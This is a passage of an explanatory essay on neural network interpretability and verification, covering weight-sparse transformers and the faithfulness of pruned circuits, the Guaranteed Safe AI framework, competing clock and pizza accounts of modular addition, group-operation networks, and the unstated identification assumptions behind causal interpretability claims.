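James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. No proof can settle whether the machine behaves as the proof assumes, because that is an empirical question.

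The logician Jon Barwise and other respondents largely accepted the distinction but denied that it made proofs pointless, since it holds for all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculations describe an idealised bridge but are still a good reason to trust the real one. On this view, a proof shows what will happen if the hardware and other software work as specified, so testers can concentrate on checking whether they do.

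Experience with compilers supports both sides. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several compilers on random programs and found errors in all of them. One was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct. Its mistranslations came from a part the proof did not cover, and another fault arose because the formal model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. The researchers found no errors of the kind the proof had ruled out, although other compilers had many such errors.

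A proof about a trained network depends on assumptions about arithmetic. The theorem about C applies to exact real numbers, but computers round, so Gross and colleagues need an additional argument to cover rounding. Proposals for provably safe AI would also need a formal model of the world in which the system acts, and that model would be much harder to check than rounding.

Even for Max-of-4, the guarantee assumes that every sequence of four numbers is equally likely as input. The networks copy numbers reliably only from about 7 upwards. Under this assumption, only about 0.01 per cent of sequences are made up entirely of smaller numbers, so they hardly affect the bound. If someone used the network only to compare numbers from 0 to 6, the theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee nothing about the network's answers.

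## Designing networks whose workings are known in advance

Decompilation, experiments and proofs from the weights all start with a trained network, and each leaves much of it unexplained. Developers could instead build systems that people can read from the start, or that come with a guarantee. Less would then depend on explaining them afterwards.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an early version of this argument in 2019 about models that courts, banks and hospitals use. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. She concluded that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences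 predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data like this, with a few meaningful columns. Nobody has a readable list of rules that can write an essay, and even Astra's plan for recognising digits worked only half the time. For language, researchers have mostly kept gradient descent and constrained it, hoping that the resulting network will be easier to interpret.

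### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all their weights to be zero. A unit with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations at once, and a person tracing a computation has fewer connections to follow.

After each ordinary training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. Training still updates the weights that were set to zero, so a connection can return if its weight becomes large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

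Training still decides which connections remain and what they do, so the mechanism is not known in advance and somebody has to find it.

Gao and colleagues look for it by pruning. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they attach a switch to every node, which is a single unit or one of the channels through which a layer reads and writes. A node that is switched off stays at its average value over the training text. An optimisation procedure then sets the switches to minimise

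task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c is the price of keeping a node. The nodes left on are the circuit. The researchers wanted the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

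### Two circuits for Python code

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in three steps.

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer writes two numbers. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head looks for a position where the first number is large, and finds the opening mark.
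3. The head copies the second number from there. A positive number makes a double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single mark more likely.

The researchers tested parts of this account separately. For example, they thought the head always looks for the same thing, so they replaced the signal that sets what it looks for with a constant on all kinds of training text. This did less than a fifth of the damage that removing the signal did.

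The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. Someone studying the wiring without a task in mind would also have to understand the other 32.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to fail in long lists because the average falls as the text grows. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 word-pieces but only 0.025 among 80. They also expected a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment to make the model close a flat list twice.

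Both failures occurred. The researchers confirmed the long-list failure in the full, unpruned model, and it also occurred in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the account than the circuit's size, because the account predicted mistakes that nobody had built into the tasks.

Some of the neatness came from the researchers, though. For the bracket circuit, they removed parts that looked redundant and rescaled two signals to compensate. They interpreted the circuits for only three tasks in this much detail. They chose those tasks because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

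### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones or as capable as the leading models.

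Making a network sparser makes it worse at predicting code. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and has smaller circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep circuits interpretable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They hope to apply this method to narrow behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception, but the results so far are preliminary.

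Without bridges, it is hard to establish that a sparse model and a dense one share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in short logical proofs. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The overlap in groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

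### Circuits that were not in the network

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the work with networks trained on short stories. On two of three language tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched the original networks and found four kinds of failure.

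The first check used a nonsense task. In the real task, a network should continue a phrase such as "when Leo ran" with "he" and "when Mia ran" with "she". The researcher changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. No network would have learned this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task was only a little harder to find.

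Another circuit lacked a step that the network relies on. One head attends strongly to the name in the full network but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The pruned circuit still works because the only signals left for the head to copy are close to zero except at names.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One node was positive for male names in the full network, but negative for female names in the circuit. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the full network its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

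The last failure matters most for predicting what a network will do on new inputs. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation was the first person's pronoun, here "him". Because the two names always had opposite genders during pruning, a circuit could get the answer by finding the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people are men or both are women. The full network was right on 81 per cent of such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the reversal rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit accurate enough on the original prompts. Many of these circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

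Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. They still thought that fixing nodes at their averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unusual activations should harm a network much more often than they help. That is reasonable for random changes, but pruning searches a huge number of possible changes for the ones that keep performance high, so it can find the rare changes that help.

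The replication is not a direct refutation, because it set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The author also limits the conclusion to the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, but the sixteenfold gain was measured with the same kind of pruning, so its size is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits.

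### Removing parts at random, or as harmfully as possible

A researcher who works on a related method replied that pruning can remove important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score for the right answer and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant. If we instead removed a random half of the nodes that look irrelevant, we would often remove only one of the two, and the score would shift by 5. The researcher therefore recommended removing random subsets, or letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset. The adversary needs restrictions, such as having to choose a single plan for a whole batch of inputs, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on particular inputs.

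Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this test into a method for ordinary language models. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece reads one pattern of activations (v) and writes another (u). For every input, the method estimates which pieces matter. The rest must be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much, including combinations that an adversary selects to do the most damage. The researchers decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights in this way and used the result to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. Their method needs no sparse training, so if it scales, it would weaken the case for paying the cost of sparsity.

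The problems with pruning can also be fixed. Layer normalisation causes some of them. When pruning removes most of the nodes, the activations shrink and normalisation magnifies the few that remain, so a weak signal can look strong enough to do the task. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) limits this magnification, requires circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the right answers, and compares only circuits that do so equally well.

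With these repairs, removing weights from a trained image classifier did not simplify its circuits. A circuit for recognising one class, such as alligators, took up 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6 and 15.9 per cent in the sparser versions. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparsity only if it is sparse during training, but does not test this. Another experiment did support the circuits that had been identified. In a classifier damaged by the removal of 70 per cent of its weights, restoring the removed weights within a class's circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent.

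### Sparse training judged without circuits

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the pruning problem by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change. They then use a language model to propose short rules for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech like *called* and *shouted*".

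A rule passes the test only if restoring the weight just where the rule applies undoes at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25 per cent. The rule may apply to at most half the positions in the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything. The strictest measure repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15.0 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably. The figure was 9.6 per cent for a sparse model from the replication, 1.5 per cent for its dense counterpart, and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70m, another dense model. Since no pruning is involved, this is independent evidence that sparse training makes networks easier to read. But most of the sampled weights in both sparse models had no rule that passed reliably, and a rule about when a weight matters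 does not explain what the weight contributes.

Another design restricts the activations instead of the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 units, but only the eight most active pass on a signal at any position. The researchers had a language model describe what a unit responds to and then use the description to predict whether the unit would respond to new text. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for units in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50 per cent for guessing.

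This kind of sparsity may be cheaper. Across 35 small models, the loss was roughly

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M measures the width of the MLP layers and K is the number of active units. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 without raising the loss requires layers about 2.3 times as wide. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models.

Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits, with a median size of 12 units. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to keep 95 per cent of the model's probability for "eat". The method searches for a small set of units that preserves the answer when all others are set to zero, so the replication's doubts apply here too. But when the researchers changed one unit that tracked hunger, words for eating became less likely, which supports that part of the account.

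### Guarantees that do not depend on reading the network

A system might also be safe by design even if nobody could read its network. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain
- a specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
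- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, in a form that others can check.

Take an AI system that plans the output of power stations. The world model would contain the physics of the grid, the range of possible demand, and the chance that a line fails. The specification could forbid overloading any line. The verifier would then try to prove something like

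P(overload in the next hour, given this plan and the world model) ≤ 10⁻⁶

If it fails, the operators reject the plan and use a simpler controller. The proof is about the plan, so nobody has to analyse the network that produced it. In compact proofs, by contrast, the theorem is about the weights.

The world model attracts the most criticism. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the AI threats people fear most involve bodies, societies and other systems too complex to model accurately enough for a proof, and that nobody could measure their starting state in enough detail. This extends Fetzer's gap between a proof and a physical machine to everything the machine can affect. The specification is difficult too. An overloaded line has a clear definition, but manipulating a customer has no accepted mathematical one, and a valid proof that relies on a bad definition could certify a harmful system.

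Supporters answer that a world model can be safe to use without being accurate, as long as it allows for enough uncertainty. An engineer who doesn't know tomorrow's demand for electricity can allow for any level within a wide range, and the guarantee holds if the true level falls inside it. Supporters add that AI systems could help write the models and proofs, which people and simple software would then check. They also point out that releasing a system after ordinary testing relies on assumptions about the world too, though these are usually left unstated.

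A cautious model works for the grid because some plans can still pass when the range is wide. For a public chatbot, a model cautious enough to cover everything people might do with an answer would include some possible harm after almost any answer, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against general-purpose assistants than against systems with a narrow job.

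The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme has a planned budget of £59 million, and its intended uses include electricity grids. For general-purpose language models, the framework was still a proposal in 2026, and no developer released such a model with a certificate of this kind.

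## Does a working copy show which mechanism the network uses?

Chris Olah's handmade curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did, but nobody knows how many other designs would have done the same. The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that could produce something, from how-actually models, which describe the ones that do produce it.

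One of Craver's cases is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce its electrical pulse very closely. They had imagined charged particles moving inside the cell membrane, but they warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism. Biologists needed decades more to identify the channels that let ions through the membrane.

The warning applies widely because different mechanisms can compute the same function, as the two absolute-value networks do. For example, a machine could add on a clock face numbered 0 to 11, where 10 + 3 = 1, by looking up the answer in a table, by adding normally and subtracting 12 from any total of 12 or more, or by turning a hand through one angle and then another.

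### Two ways to add on a circle

Researchers have studied this kind of addition more than almost any other task for small networks and have found two rotation-like methods that are easy to confuse. Both begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. With w = 360°/12 = 30°, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa).

In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles:

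cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each candidate answer c the score

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

Attention can multiply activations, but units that only add their inputs and apply σ can't easily do so. The "pizza" algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points:

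average = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the average gives half the sum, which leaves an ambiguity. The numbers 1 and 3 average to a point in the direction of 2, while 7 and 9 average to a point in the direction of 8. Yet both pairs add up to 4, since 16 is 4 on this clock. Each answer therefore belongs to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. The network can merge opposite slices using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The result is approximately

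pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The only difference from the clock score is the first factor, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

Suppose a = 3 and b = 9. Their angles are 90° and 270°, so the points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the average is (0, 0), the centre of the circle. The first factor is therefore 0, and every candidate answer scores 0. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) also average to the centre, so the network can't distinguish the three sums, 0, 8 and 10, from this circle alone. The clock's formulas give the right answer for 3 and 9. The cosine is 0 · 0 − 1 · (−1) = 1 and the sine is 0, which is the position of the number 0.

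### Finding the weak spot in trained networks

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer learned the clock. Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some did not fit this account. Their Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer. Model A was the same except that its attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both models learned the task perfectly.

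The score a model gives the right answer should depend on the difference a − b in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. The researchers therefore measured how much this score varied among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value of 0 means that the difference determines the score. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

They also compared the effects of slightly shifting each point. The pizza algorithm needs only the sum of the two points, so a small shift in either should change the scores in the same way. In the clock algorithm, the effect of shifting one point depends on where the other is. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in Model A and 33 per cent similar in Model B.

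With an odd number of positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite. Model A still gets these pairs right because it uses several circles, and the step from one number to the next is a different size on each. For two numbers that differ by 10, the first factor in the pizza score is 0.03 on one of its main circles and 0.13 on another, but 0.93 on the third. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for pairs with particular differences, as the pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles, Model A's accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while Model B still got everything right.

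The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in Model A's scores on a single circle. The clock formula explained 75 per cent, although it describes a different computation. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75 per cent as a fair match and attributed the rest to noise.

Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by blending fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. They also found possible hybrids. But only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

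### One mechanism or two?

Later researchers argued that the clock and the pizza are variants of one mechanism. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied both of Zhong and colleagues' designs along with plain MLPs. In all of them, the input to a typical first-layer unit was close to

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

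where w varies between groups of units and the offsets φ₁ and φ₂ vary between individual units. Such a unit is active only for a range of answers around the right one. Units with different values of w have different ranges, and together they single out one answer.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their view, networks do an approximate version of this, and the clock and the pizza are two ways of doing it.

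Craver's distinction helps sort the evidence for this common account. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) supplies the how-possibly part. It sets a network's weights by formula, using units like these whose output weights have the offset φ₁ + φ₂, and proves that the chance of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The proof would hold even if no trained network had ever resembled this one.

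We have to observe trained networks to find out whether they do look like that. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in trained two-layer networks each unit settles on a single frequency, and its output offset lies close to the sum of its two input offsets, as in the formula. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes the units of a trained network as voters, each biased by its own frequency and offset, whose combined vote favours the right answer. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training doesn't guarantee such units, since a network with only one unit need not settle on a single frequency.

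*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that the clock does not occur in these networks at all. The researchers downloaded a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. If the "clock" network used the clock, attention should already have turned each pair into a point on the circle at the angle of its sum. Instead, the inputs to the first-layer units formed a filled disc in both networks, as averages would. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza from the clock. The researchers found the same pattern in hundreds of networks they trained. They conclude that the clock is plausible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. If they are right, for two years researchers mistook a how-possibly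 model for a how-actually one.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share a first step, but it doesn't by itself explain why Models A and B scored 0.17 and 0.85 on the distance test. Whether that gap means they use different mechanisms depends on what someone needs to know. The gap matters little to McCracken and colleagues, who want a description that fits every network trained on the task, but it matters to an engineer who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

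Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a previously undescribed arrangement. Networks that receive the two numbers separately, without adding them first, keep both points, which takes four coordinates instead of the two needed for the average. These networks have no weak spot at opposite numbers, so they would get a high value on the distance test without using the clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks whose first-layer units have separate weights for each number. Values that high rule out the pizza but do not show that the networks use the clock.

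### Two accounts of the same networks

A similar dispute concerns groups, which are sets whose members combine according to certain rules. Examples are addition on a clock face and the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. One shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles, x and y, and output the combined shuffle xy.

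Their account generalises the clock. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). Such an assignment is called a representation. (On the clock face, the matrices are rotations.) Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer z the score

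trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)

where z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when z is the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel.

They had evidence from both the network's outputs and its internals. The formula, applied to just two representations, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. They could also extract the entries of ρ(xy) from the activations. Performance collapsed when they removed the components described in their account, but stayed the same or improved when they removed the rest.

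Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and explained it differently. A coset here is a batch of shuffles with something in common, such as the 24 that move the first card to third place. In their account, a unit receives one signal from x and one from y, and the two cancel when the combined shuffle is in the unit's batch. Otherwise, the unit favours every shuffle outside that batch.

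Suppose the network has 25 units, one for each combination of card and place, and each can give a shuffle one vote. The right shuffle places five cards, so it belongs to five units' batches. Those five units stay silent, and the other 20 all vote for it. A shuffle that differs only by exchanging two cards belongs to the batches of two active units, which don't vote for it, so it gets 18 votes. The network would then find the answer by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

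Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering the networks, and the results fitted it. Swapping the weights for the two inputs cut the average accuracy to 1 per cent. Reversing the sign of one input's weights cut it to 0, but reversing both signs did not lower it. Replacing σ with the absolute value improved the networks' predictions.

The interventions gave similar results on networks that could not be using cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add on a circle of 53 positions. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole circle, which are no use for elimination. Swapping the weights cut accuracy to about 4 per cent, reversing one sign cut it to 0, reversing both did no harm, and using the absolute value again helped. The interventions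 did not refute the coset account, but they gave little reason to prefer it.

Two explanations of the same model therefore had evidence supporting them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two proposed mechanisms mutually inconsistent, and use the case to argue that the field needs agreed criteria for choosing between explanations.

### A unified account and its proofs

Wu and colleagues found that the observations behind both accounts were correct. In all the networks they examined, each unit drew on a single representation, and its input weights were nearly constant on cosets. But neither account was complete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how units that only add and apply σ could multiply matrices. The coset account left many of the weights undetermined, and some weights that satisfy it would produce a network that can't do the task.

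What both had missed is easiest to picture with four cards. Each of the 24 shuffles of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its four corners in the same way. For five cards, there are five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. In the simplest case, the network has a unit for every pair of corners, one for the x side and one for the y side. Up to scale, the units together compute

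score of z = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × σ(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners b and b′, the dots measure how far two directions agree, and a is a direction that all the units share.

Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only rearrange the corners, and the sum includes every pair, the corners can be relabelled so that x and y disappear from the expression inside σ. The score then depends only on how z differs from the right answer. An ideal network of this kind would therefore get all 14,400 pairs of shuffles right by the same margin.

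This accounts for both earlier findings. The terms are built from a representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen. All shuffles that send a corner to the same place also give a unit the same value, which produces the cosets. It also explains Chughtai and colleagues' observation that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the shuffles much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs five corners and so at least 25 units, while the other needs ten corners and at least 100.

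Wu and colleagues then turned the account into a compact proof. Their program uses a trained network's weights to build the ideal network that the account describes, and finds the ideal network's margin with a single run. It then calculates how far the trained network's scores could differ from the ideal ones on each pair of inputs. Where the margin is larger than this difference, the trained network must give the right answer.

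They applied it to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Unified account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Unified account, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the others. It was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. In some networks the direction a varied from unit to unit, and in others there were no units for some pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, all of which were right on practically every input.

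The zeros for the coset account are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers have to decide how to turn an informal account into a bound. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic about the parts the account leaves open. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier accounts.

The successful cases here are good evidence about the mechanism, even though a proof of accuracy need not reveal it, because the ideal network has a counterpart for every unit of the trained network and can replace it on nearly every input. This comes close to meeting the strictest axiom that Palumbo and colleagues proposed, that a program should compile back into the original network. But getting this evidence took a close study of one task, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) still presents the older accounts, based on representations and cosets,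 as alternative explanations of how networks combine shuffles.

### Matching more than the answers

Defenders of reconstruction can accept all of this and still require a copy to do more: go through the same internal steps as the network, make the same mistakes, and behave the same way on new inputs. Few rival mechanisms will match a network in all these respects. The pizza algorithm supports their view. It gives the same answers as the clock algorithm but treats nearly opposite numbers differently, and Zhong and colleagues could see that difference in the scores.

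Most of these comparisons are experiments, however. To compare mistakes, researchers have to predict them from the copy and then run the network. Model A made no mistakes until Zhong and colleagues intervened by removing some of its circles. To compare internal steps, researchers have to record activations or read the weights, and then decide what would count as a mismatch. On a small task, they can also run out of new inputs. Addition with 59 positions has only 3,481 pairs, and once someone has tried them all, rivals that agree on every answer can be told apart only by their scores or their internal steps.

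Wu and colleagues' proof is the deductive part of the case, but it too began with observation. They found the structure by fitting matrices to the weights and looking for patterns. In one step, they guessed a relation by analogy with modular addition and then checked it.

Construction supplies a mechanism specified in enough detail to yield predictions, which experiments can't do on their own. Researchers could predict that the scores should shrink by exactly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| only after working out the pizza algorithm's formula. Trying to build a complete ideal network also exposes gaps in an explanation. It exposed gaps in the coset account that Stander and colleagues' interventions had not revealed.

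But a demanding comparison can only rule out rival mechanisms that somebody has thought of. The clock looked secure until Zhong and colleagues described the pizza. Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described the arrangement that keeps both points. About two-thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers lacked the clear circles that the clock and the pizza both require. These problems arose even though the task takes one line to define and the networks were small enough to test on every input.

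## Does passing an experiment show which mechanism the network uses?

An experiment counts against every mechanism that predicts a different result, but it can't distinguish between those that predict the result observed. Several mechanisms can therefore remain possible even when the score is perfect.

Suppose the network that adds three digits has no intermediate sum. Three units hold a, b and c, and the output unit adds them in one step. A researcher who suspects that the network computes S = a + b looks for S in a combination of units, as researchers now often do, and chooses the average of the first two. To replace that average with the source input's, the researcher shifts both units by the same amount. With a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 7, 0), the averages are 1.5 and 5.5, so both units go up by 4 and the network outputs 5 + 6 + 3 = 14. The hypothesis also predicts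 14, because the source's S is 11 and the base's c is 3.

This works for every pair of inputs. But a researcher who thinks the network adds b and c first could swap the average of the last two units and do equally well. On the same inputs, the output is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, which matches the predicted 1 + 7. A third researcher could succeed with a + c. All three incompatible accounts would get an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00, although the network follows none of them.

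### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification." A validation score reports what happened when researchers intervened. Identification also requires a reason to think that only one mechanism could have produced that result, and any such reason rests on assumptions. For activation patching, they list three:

- The chosen parts account for every route by which the information has its effect.
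- The patch does not switch on a route that is normally idle.
- The score measures the property that the claim is about.

The second assumption can fail without any sign of it in the score. Suppose a network should return its input x. Unit 1 holds x but isn't connected to the output, unit 2 is always zero, and unit 3 holds x. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it normally depends only on unit 3. An experimenter then runs the network on 3, but replaces the average of units 1 and 2 with its value from a run on 7. This raises both units by 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, just as it would if the network normally used that average to carry x. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that patching can mislead researchers in this way.

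Lin and Liu audited ten papers to find out whether they state their assumptions. The papers covered circuit discovery, activation patching, causal abstraction, probing (reading a property off the activations with a simple classifier) and sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of features from a network's activations. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with caveats. The other two made the distinction, and both were about how such methods fail.

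Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. Two other people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are a poor guide to a paper's sections. They also disagreed about how fully 43 per cent of the papers disclosed their assumptions. The audit therefore can't establish how common the omission is across the field, and Lin and Liu don't claim that it does. Their argument that causal claims need assumptions doesn't depend on the audit.

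Unstated assumptions can turn out to be false. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often assume that a network has one correct list of features, but when Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model in 2025, about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Economists already follow a similar norm, which makes clear what a critic has to attack, though it hasn't ended their disputes.

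### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims on the bottom rung describe associations, for example that certain activations tend to occur when a model refuses a request. Claims on the middle rung describe the effects of interventions, for example that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. Claims on the top rung describe single cases, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request it had complied with. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

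Many published interpretations conclude more than their evidence supports. For example, a description that predicts when a feature will be active is evidence of an association, but people often conclude that the feature is the model's own version of the concept described.

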